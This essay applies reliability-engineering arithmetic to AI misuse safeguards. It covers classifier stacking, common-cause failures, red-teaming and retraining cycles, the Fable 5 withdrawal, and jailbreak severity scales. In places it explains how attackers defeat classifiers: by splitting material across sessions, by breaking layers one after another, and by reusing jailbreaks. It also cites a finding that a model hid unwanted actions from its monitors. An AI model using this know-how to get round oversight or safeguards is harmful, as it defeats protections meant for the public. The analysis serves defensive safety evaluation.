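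Averaged over five benchmarks, the guard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.41% of safe ones. Much of this speed comes from training on partial answers. When Yu and colleagues added them to the full answers in the training data, the share caught within two sentences on one benchmark rose from 61% to 89%. They count sentences from the start of the response, not from the first harmful sentence. If the first sentence is harmful and the guard flags the response at the second, the first has already been sent.

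Wei and colleagues check every token before release. On a model with 8 billion parameters, this added 2.33 milliseconds per token, so a 1,024-token output took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32. They measured one request at a time on one graphics processor, and a busy commercial service could be much slower. Both papers report average delays, but the engineering rule requires the worst case.

OpenAI's activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are a compromise, since text streams to the user until a classifier pauses it for a second check. The user keeps any text received before the pause, so the credit for this design depends on how early the pause usually comes.

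### Partial answers across many sessions

Stopping each answer in time may not be enough if the attacker comes back. A streaming classifier resets its score with every new conversation, but the attacker keeps the text from earlier ones. In the baseline illustration, each halted answer releases up to 36 harmful tokens, and 60 are enough to be useful. Two halted answers that cover different parts of the same material could therefore give the attacker enough, yet a test that scored answers separately would count both as successes for the safeguard.

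The risk from these fragments depends on what they contain. The opening of a harmful answer is often general, and an attacker who never gets past it gains little from collecting more openings. The risk is greater when the useful part is short, or when a later question can pick up where the last answer stopped.

Only a safeguard that monitors activity across conversations can deal with this, and it has its own process safety time, measured in days. For example, if an attacker needs 40 exchanges and completes ten a day, the developer has four days to notice the pattern and act. Stricter blocking for a suspicious account takes effect sooner than a full investigation, but the developer has to know which exchanges belong to the same person. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one user instead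 of the whole company. The identifier is optional, and a person with several accounts may still appear to be several people.

### Actions that nobody can withdraw

Agents are models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent's command can do harm as soon as it runs, whether or not anyone reads the text. Some commands are only a few tokens long, so a classifier that needs nine harmful tokens to pass its threshold could fail to flag them. The system therefore has to hold back the complete command and check it before it runs. This delay is probably easier to accept than in a chat, because many tools take seconds to respond anyway.

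In a test by AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. A safeguard that halted a real attack of this kind at step 20 would prevent the final damage, but the intruder would keep any access or data obtained by then. The safeguard's credit should therefore depend on whether the harm is stolen data or a shutdown at the very end.

OpenAI also trains its models to ask the user for confirmation before taking high-risk actions on a computer. This protects people from an agent's mistakes, but it gets no credit as a safeguard against misuse because a malicious user will confirm.

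It is also unclear how well a classifier can judge a command in isolation. AISI found that monitors that saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. That test concerned a model hiding unwanted actions from its user, not a user with bad intentions, so the result may not apply directly to misuse. But a single command often looks the same in an attack as in routine maintenance, so an analyst should expect a higher PFD for checks on commands than for checks on written answers until someone has measured both.

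## Whether stacked classifiers earn separate credit

An analyst who gives separate credit to an input classifier, an output classifier and the main model's refusal training multiplies their PFDs, so the combined PFD looks very low. By this calculation, two classifiers that each miss one in 20 harmful exchanges would together miss only one in 400.

As with the relief valve and the shutdown, the product is right only if the two are independent. In general,

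P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

The last term is a conditional probability. It will often be higher than the second classifier's ordinary PFD, because whatever made an exchange hard for one classifier may make it hard for the other too.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually handle this problem with a single number. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of safeguards for AI agents, calls the beta factor the standard treatment of common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also defeat its partner. The remaining share, 1 − β, is independent. For two components with the same PFD, p,

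P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose two classifiers each have a PFD of 0.05 and β is 0.2 (both numbers are invented). Then

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116

The two classifiers both miss the same exchange about 1.16% of the time, so their combined credit is 86. If their misses were independent, the rate would be 0.25% and the credit would be 400. The second classifier misses 23% of the exchanges that the first misses, so adding it multiplies the credit by about 4. An analyst who tested it alone would have expected a factor of 20.

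Most of the 1.16% comes from the shared causes, so adding layers of the same kind raises the credit little. A third classifier with the same shared weaknesses would raise it from 86 to 99. Halving β to 0.1 instead would raise it to 142 without a new classifier.

The model assumes equal PFDs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also works for unequal ones:

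P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' failures on the same inputs. In the example above, it is about 0.19. Even a correlation this low makes joint failures more than four times as common as they would be if the failures were independent.

### Lessons from diverse software

Software engineers faced the same question when they tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out more or less independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults are not necessarily independent in the same way.

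Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical account of why they might not. Some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on demand x. One program then fails with probability E[θ], the average over all demands. Two programs, written by teams that never met, both fail with probability

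E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of easy harmful requests and 41% of hard ones, and one harmful request in ten is hard. Each classifier then has a PFD of 5%. Even if their misses are independent among requests of the same difficulty, both classifiers miss 1.69% of harmful requests, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent overall. This can happen without shared code, data or staff, so a developer who bought the second classifier from another company could have the same problem.

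A second program can still help despite this result, and the journal version by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gives a condition under which several programs are better than one. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If entirely different tenths of the requests were hard for the two classifiers in the example, both would fail only 0.09% of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. Diversity can therefore, in principle, earn more than full separate credit, but an analyst would need evidence that the hard cases differ.

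The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently found that they did not. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities had written from the same specification. Each version ran a million automated tests, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, recounts that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later paper on the same programs, stresses that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that did not protect them from failing together.

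Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed the work, which tested only whether failures were statistically independent. They had also limited their original conclusion to the problem the programmers solved. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust the assumption of independence, but it doesn't provide a value of β for classifiers.

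Improving the components can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Similarly, retraining two classifiers on the same reported jailbreaks could make each more reliable but the pair less diverse.

Classifier developers can justify assuming independence much more easily than aircraft engineers can, because classifiers operate at lower levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Two classifiers with PFDs of 0.05, however, should fail together on 0.25% of demands if they are independent, and by the rule of three, about 1,200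 tests without a joint failure would support that figure. But an analyst who can run those tests has measured the pair directly and no longer needs to assume independence.

### Measured dependence between AI safeguards

Yang directly measured pairs of safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. Four language models acted as judges, and a separate layer applied 174 text-matching rules. Of 1,119 labelled actions, the safeguards were supposed to block 560.

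| Pair | Missed alone | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The pair of judges earns a credit of 19 and the mixed pair 80, even though the rules are the weakest of these layers when tested alone. Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives β of about 0.46. Yang instead converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers of the same average quality that would miss as much:

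n = ln P(all fail) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges count as 1.3 layers, and the mixed pair counts as 2.1. Solo accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing the second layer.

Difficulty explains some of the overlap between judges, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Yang could not determine how much, because the estimates range from 32% to 62% depending on how difficulty is measured and whether passing an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss.

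These results don't justify giving text-matching rules full credit against jailbreaks. Nobody attacked these safeguards, and Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a test set from areas they weren't written for. Two language models are probably a less diverse pair than they look, and that finding does apply to jailbreaks.

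*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Two classifiers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so the measure can't supply a β. Still, a developer who fine-tunes every classifier from its own best models is combining the kind of models whose errors were most correlated.

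Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and tested them with an automated attacker that had information about the safeguards. The attacker succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguards, 3% with a guard classifier alone, and 2.3% with all seven safeguards. The test could not distinguish the last two rates. A risk account that credited each of the seven separately would therefore have included six credits that the test did not support.

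They then removed the guard and tested the other six safeguards. The strongest of the six alone let through 65%. An analyst would have predicted 47% for all six together from separate tests of each, but the stack let through 57%. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member. These safeguards were weak, and four of the seven barely changed the model's response to adversarial prompts, so the figures are little evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial system. The direction of the error is more troubling, because in every comparison large enough to show a difference, the estimate from separate tests overstated the stack's protection.

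### The component test of January 2025

The best public evidence on the separate contributions of Anthropic's classifiers comes from Sharma and colleagues, who replayed a sample of bounty prompts with more and more safeguards in place.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success | Reduction from the added safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% | |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 1.1 |
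| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 7 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4 |

Each factor in the last column is conditional, measured only on what the earlier safeguards missed. The 4 means that the output classifier let through a quarter of the harmful answers that had already got past the refusal training and the input classifier. The factors therefore multiply to the overall reduction of 32, whether or not the safeguards are independent.

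Permanently crediting the two classifiers with factors of 7 and 4 would be wrong. The text of the paper gives no success rate for the output classifier alone, so readers can't tell how much the two overlap. If, for example, the output classifier alone would also have reduced 14% to 2%, independent classifiers would together have let through about 0.3% instead of 0.5%, and whichever one the researchers added first would have been credited with the factor of 7. Only the combined factor of 28 can be attributed to the system they tested. Rounding also makes the factor of 4 uncertain, since a reported 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the factor anywhere between about 3 and 5.5.

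A larger problem is that the prompts were fixed. Participants in the bounty wrote them while facing both classifiers, and they could see what the system blocked. If only the input classifier had existed, they would have focused on it and probably beaten it more than 2% of the time. The replay may therefore undervalue the output classifier. It is biased toward overvaluing the complete stack, because a future attacker doesn't have to draw at random from old prompts. An attacker who finds one of the 0.5% of prompts that succeeded can send more like it, and the classifiers may not reduce the risk from those prompts at all.

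Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused questions: whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard by writing a new prompt for each one, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and what an attacker can achieve against the assembled system. They show that the answer to one doesn't determine the others. An analyst can answer the second question by replaying prompts, but a risk account needs the success rate against the assembled system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source pipeline that let through none of a set of severely harmful requests under standard attacks, but 71% when they defeated its layers one after another.

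### A probe and a classifier as a pair

A developer who wants less overlap can look for a safeguard that uses different information. For example, an activation probe reads the guarded model's internal state, while an external classifier reads the text.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Each classifier ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious, and the rank correlation was lower between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's also produced the lowest attack success rate in their tests, substantially lower than either achieved alone. Averaging the scores of two external classifiers reduced the rate only modestly.

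This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it does not justify multiplying two PFDs. The rank correlation covers all the exchanges, and two classifiers can rank most of them differently but still miss the same few dangerous ones. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to score it, which tends to make the result look better, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and its partner.

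The probe is also less independent of the external classifiers than its different input suggests, because it was trained on scores from another Anthropic classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Where that classifier was confidently wrong, the probe would have learned the mistake. Another reason for caution is that Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe, which was good at separating ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones, blocked none of the hundred prompts their attacker had optimized.

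### Causes that classifiers share

Eckhardt and Lee's theory covers teams that share only the problem. Classifiers from one developer usually share much more, and an analyst can inspect most of what they share.

The clearest case is an omission in the constitution, the written rules used to train the classifiers. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous activity, every classifier trained on it will tend to let that activity through, and β for those requests is close to 1. Testing won't reveal the omission if the testers take their questions from the same rules.

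Sharma and colleagues generated the training examples for both classifiers in the same way, so an attack technique missing from one classifier's training data is probably missing from the other's. A shared base model is a related concern. In the first bounty, both classifiers and the model they guarded were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later Anthropic system used Claude Haiku 3.5 for the input classifier and a smaller internal model for the output classifier, which may have helped somewhat, but the training method was the same.

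A less obvious link between classifiers is how their thresholds are set. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false refusals by the whole system, so each classifier's PFD depends on the other's threshold. A developer who adds a third classifier and keeps the same limits may have to make the first two more lenient. The new layer's contribution is then what it catches minus what the others miss as a result, and testing the new layer alone cannot measure this.

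Finally, the classifiers share servers and the software that stops an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks however good the classifiers are. The clearest example so far is the single setting that switched off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors, a failure for which β was exactly 1. The model behind a layer can also change unnoticed. In Yang's study, the provider served a different model from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign was the field that records which model answered.

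Physical installations often separate protection from ordinary control for this reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the ATLAS detector at CERN has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine control system. A developer could do something similar by giving one classifier its own means of stopping an answer. That would remove one shared cause of failure, but the classifiers would still share their rules, data and base model.

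### When one layer beats two

Anthropic's exchange classifier is hard to fit into any system that credits each layer separately, because it replaced two layers with one, and red-teamers then found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often per query. The counts are small, and the guarded model also changed, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think that change matters much because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

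Suppose the improvement is real, and an exchange classifier fails half as often as the invented pair from earlier, which fails together 1.16% of the time. The exchange classifier would have a PFD of 0.58% and a credit of 172. If the old pair's credit had been calculated by multiplying the two classifiers' separate PFDs, it would have been 400. The upgrade would then appear to remove more than half the protection, and a developer with a target to meet would have a reason to keep the worse system.

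Merging the two classifiers removed a shared weakness, since some attacks had been hard for both to detect. It also removed the backup, so if the exchange classifier has a blind spot, no other classifier can catch what it misses. Cunningham and colleagues say an exchange classifier could work alongside an output classifier, but they chose the simpler design, so their bounties have not tested the combination. Putting an input classifier in front would probably add little, because the exchange classifier is itself a reused input classifier.

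### Three accounting rules

An analyst can give a stack of classifiers one credit, or give each classifier either discounted or full credit. The table applies these three rules to two classifiers, each with a PFD of 0.05. The test result in the first row is invented.

| Rule | PFD of the pair | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| One credit, from 12 successes in 1,000 attacks on the pair (95% upper bound) | 1.9% | 51 |
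| Discounted credits, β = 0.46 as for Yang's two judges | 2.4% | 42 |
| Discounted credits, β = 0.2 | 1.16% | 86 |
| Full separate credits | 0.25% | 400 |

Giving the whole stack a single credit is the safest default. It requires no estimate of β, and a test of the live system covers the thresholds and servers as well as the classifiers. It also lets a developer merge layers without appearing to lose protection. The bounties already test the stack as a whole, because participants attack all the layers at once. Refusal training was in place throughout, so multiplying a bounty result by a further credit for it would count it twice.

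A combined credit does not show how much each classifier contributes, and changing any classifier puts the whole figure in doubt. Estimating the combined credit also takes more tests as the stack improves.

Discounted credits are more useful for planning, such as deciding whether a second classifier is worth adding, but β is hard to choose. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.46 halves the credit in the table, and no published β exists for misuse classifiers under adaptive attack. A cautious analyst could set β to 1, which credits only the better classifier and gives a credit of 20. Any lower value should come from a test in which attackers faced both classifiers, and the analyst should report β along with the credit so that others can dispute it.

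Giving each layer full separate credit requires direct evidence that the layers' joint failure rate is as low as the product of their individual failure rates. No published test has shown this for two text classifiers from the same developer. Separate credit is more plausible for safeguards that judge different things, such as a classifier that reads an exchange and a vetting process that checks who the customer is. Account bans that depend on classifier flags are a weaker candidate, because they won't happen if the classifier never flags anything.

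Even vetting may not be independent of a classifier, because a well-funded group is more likely than a novice both to find a jailbreak and to pass an identity check. If the earlier example had novices and experts in place of easy and hard requests, and each safeguard stopped 99% of the novices but only 59% of the experts, the two would again fail together 1.69% of the time. Here the analyst can partly correct the problem by calculating the credit separately for novices and experts. Within each group the multiplication may be roughly right, and for the experts it gives a credit of about 6.

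## Testing and retraining after deployment

A plant engineer can credit a shutdown valve with a PFD of 0.01 only as long as somebody keeps testing and repairing it. The valve may seize a month after installation, and without a test nobody would notice, because normal operation never requires it to close. A misuse classifier's credit also goes out of date, partly because attackers find new jailbreaks and partly because developers keep changing the models and the classifiers.

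### The arithmetic of proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that normal operation hides. Suppose dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and every T years a technician tests the device and restores it to full working order. At time t after a test, the chance that it has already failed unnoticed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half of λT:

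PFD_avg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A hypothetical valve that sticks once in 50 years on average (λ = 0.02 per year) and is tested every year has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Testing it every six months would halve the PFD without any change to the valve.

The formula assumes that the test finds every failure, which real tests often don't. A technician who closes a valve only partway, so that the plant can keep running, may not discover that it can't close fully. Test coverage, C, is the share of dangerous failures that the test reveals. The rest remain until somebody overhauls or replaces the device after L years:

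PFD_avg ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

With 90% coverage and a 20-year life, the same valve has a PFD of 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029, almost three times as high. Testing twice as often would now lower the PFD by only 0.0045.

Management of change applies when somebody alters the device. Under IEC 61511, engineers can swap in an identical part without a new analysis. Before making any other modification to a safety function, they must assess how it could affect safety and get authorisation. Afterwards, they must repeat any checks the change could have invalidated.

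### An undiscovered jailbreak as a hidden failure

For a classifier, a jailbreak that the developer doesn't know about corresponds to the stuck valve. Red-teaming is the proof test and retraining is the repair. The exposure time runs from when an attacker has a working jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so it includes the time the developer takes to discover it.

As an illustration, suppose a new jailbreak appears on average 91 days after the developer fixed the last one, and finding and fixing it takes 14 days. The share of time with a jailbreak open is

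14 / (91 + 14) = 0.133

Attackers who always hold the current jailbreak get through about 13% of the time, so the credit against them is at most 7.5. If the developer could find and fix each jailbreak in 7 days, they would get through 7% of the time and the limit would rise to 14. A clean test result also becomes less reliable with time. If jailbreaks arrive at random at the same assumed rate, a classifier with no open jailbreak today has a 28% chance of having one appear within 30 days and a 63% chance within 91.

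Most attackers won't have the current jailbreak. If one in ten has it and gets through 14% of the time, and the rest get through 1% of the time, the overall probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 2.3% and the credit, 1/PFD, is 43. About 60% of the successful attacks would come from attackers who have the jailbreak.

The average PFD assumes that demands arrive independently of failures, as pressure surges in a reactor do, but an attacker can save his questions until he has a jailbreak that works. The 13% therefore understates the risk he poses, which depends on whether he can finish before the developer blocks the jailbreak. If his project takes only four days, as in the earlier example of 40 exchanges, cutting the exposure time from 14 days to 7 won't stop him, even though it nearly halves the average PFD. He also keeps the answers after the fix. An analyst should therefore compare the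 exposure time with both the length of the attacker's project and the time between jailbreaks.

Low test coverage is as harmful for classifiers as it is in a plant. Suppose new jailbreaks arrive once every 91 days on average, even while others are open. If red-teaming finds all of them and each stays open for 14 days, at least one is open about 14% of the time. Now suppose red-teaming finds only 80%, and the other 20% stay open until the developer replaces the classifier, which happens every 182 days. At least one is then open 27% of the time. Halving the time that the detected jailbreaks stay open would reduce this to 22%, while raising coverage to 90% would reduce it to 21%. A developer that already fixes jailbreaks quickly might therefore benefit more from spending additional money on finding them.

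Some hidden failures are much easier to test for than others. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractor traffic for eleven months. A daily test on that route, using a prompt the classifiers should always block, would have revealed the failure on the first day. This test would not detect new jailbreaks, but it should catch nearly all switched-off filters and broken halts, and it takes almost no effort to run.

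### Automated search

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It also committed to running automated red-teaming continuously while the models are deployed. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI staff reproduce it, add a mitigation and test again.

Continuous search brings the test interval close to zero for the kinds of attack it can find. It doesn't necessarily improve coverage, because spending more GPU-hours on a test doesn't ensure that it finds the jailbreaks attackers use. OpenAI could estimate coverage from the jailbreaks that outsiders report. If its search had already found eight of the last ten, coverage would be around 80% for attackers who work like those outsiders.

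In August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model that it trains to attack other models by having it play against them. OpenAI says GPT-Red is currently particularly strong at prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text from a tool or web page to try to take control of a model. Resistance to GPT-Red would therefore be weaker evidence of protection against a user who wants help with a weapon than against prompt injection.

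### Whether a fix covers a class or one instance

The 91 days in the illustration depend on a fix forcing attackers to find a new jailbreak rather than rework the old one. If the fix blocks only the reported prompt and an attacker can rework it in a week, a jailbreak works for 14 of every 21 days, and the credit against people who have it drops to 1.5.

Google has argued that repairing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, saying that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They give no success rates, but the claim is plausible. A developer could have a language model write many variations on a reported attack and add them to the training data. Sharma and colleagues did much the same with known techniques when they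 built the original classifiers.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July 2026, testers who ran the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. This is indirect evidence that retraining can work, since at least two developers seem to have closed off many known techniques at once. That protection may not extend to unfamiliar techniques. The UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks similar to the one whose success rate OpenAI had just reduced to zero on CyberGym.

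A developer can measure how well a fix generalizes by asking the people who found the jailbreak to get past the fix, and recording how long they take. Replaying the original prompts nearly always makes the fix look better than it is. Replaying jailbreaks from earlier repairs is also useful, because retraining a neural network on new examples can worsen its performance on old ones.

Retraining can also raise false refusals, because the quickest way to block a new attack is to block more of everything that resembles it. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that this causes friction for legitimate users. The tenfold increase is not a risk reduction factor, because some of the extra blocked activity was harmless.

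### When the guarded model changes

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. The July versions remained in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were available at once. A credit for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have been ambiguous unless it gave the month of the version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for these updates, describes a partial version of management of change. OpenAI retested the new models' capabilities and gave them the same risk designations as before, so it applied the same safeguards. This addresses whether the scenarios have become more dangerous, but not whether the safeguards still have the same PFD. In the August card's jailbreak test, the models performed comparably to their recent predecessors, but OpenAI ran the test without the full production safeguards, so it can't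 show whether their PFD has changed.

Carrying a credit over to a new model is easier to defend for a classifier that reads only text, because such a classifier may work about as well on text from a slightly different model. Activation classifiers, which OpenAI tunes to each model, need a new test.

OpenAI has a cheaper way to check a new model on ordinary traffic. Before releasing Sol in July, it took recorded conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labeled the results with software. The method predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. When OpenAI used it to reproduce GPT-5.5's own known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2, which is excellent by the standards of LOPA. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. Operators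 therefore need to manage changes to the test as well as changes to the device. The method can't replace red-teaming, because ordinary conversations contain few determined attackers.

A change elsewhere in the system can alter a credit even if the classifier stays the same. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so an analyst would have had to recalculate the credit for routing.

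Developers replace models often enough to make retesting a serious burden. By November 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports, including one on an OpenAI model dated 17 November and one on a Google model dated the next day. If a thorough bounty takes two months, the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

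In June 2026, the US government in effect withdrew credit for one developer's classifiers, then restored it less than three weeks later. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
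| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

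Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the technique had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within their safety margin, which are probably harmless.

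If that is right, the classifier was reducing risk very little in this case, because an attacker could have got the same help from another model. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to the Mythos class. That claim is more important but harder to establish, because it depends on what other people might have done with the technique, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of it.

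Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and more than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed it. According to The Record, the signatories warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without good reason. They also echoed Anthropic's argument that applying the same standard to every developer would halt practically all new releases.

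The government's action is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to a measured risk. Three days after launch, officials could not have known how far the technique would go. Plant operators who discover that a critical shutdown doesn't work will often stop the process until it is repaired, without first waiting for an estimate of the new probability of failure on demand. Stopping also limits exposure. Fable 5 was open to the public for at most three or four days before the suspension, although the repair took until the end of the month. However, every legitimate user lost the model for almost three weeks.

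The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. For attackers who use exactly that technique, that block rate would justify a credit of over 100. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on the technique. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Officials reviewed the fix before they lifted the controls. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online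 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

If CAISI thought the old safeguards were also very strong, it is hard to say what had changed between 12 and 30 June apart from one narrow technique. A risk account could have been more selective than an export control, which applies to the whole model, because a narrow jailbreak should lower the credit only in the scenarios it helps with.

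Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users may discover software vulnerabilities with the successor model, but not develop exploits for them, and that this is partly why the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June by getting past the classifier would presumably be permitted now. A comparison of failure rates before and after the change would show an improvement partly because some outputs that used to count as failures no longer do.

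### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In June, neither side had an agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

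The rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum rating. Raters may go higher, for example if no fix is available soon, but not lower. The Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models holds.

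The capability gain from a jailbreak can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Analysts therefore need to reassess severity ratings over time, even if the jailbreak and the model never change.

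The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar scheme in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3, with capability gain again the most important. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

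0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* introduced a score for jailbreak tactics that does not start from capability gain. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that the framework's modules grade how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100, and combine the grades into a score out of 10. A jailbreak that extracts a complete account of something in any chemistry textbook could score well and still be CJS-0. Capability gain is more useful for risk accounting, since credit is given for preventing harm that would otherwise have happened. But it is harder to measure, because the rater has to know what every other available tool can do.

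An analyst could use the axes without adding them up. Capability gain and breadth indicate which scenarios should lose credit, while the other two indicate how many attackers will soon have the jailbreak. In the earlier illustration, one attacker in ten had the current jailbreak and the credit was 43. If jailbreaks were so easy to obtain that every attacker had the current one, the credit would be 7.

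### Reporting and disclosure

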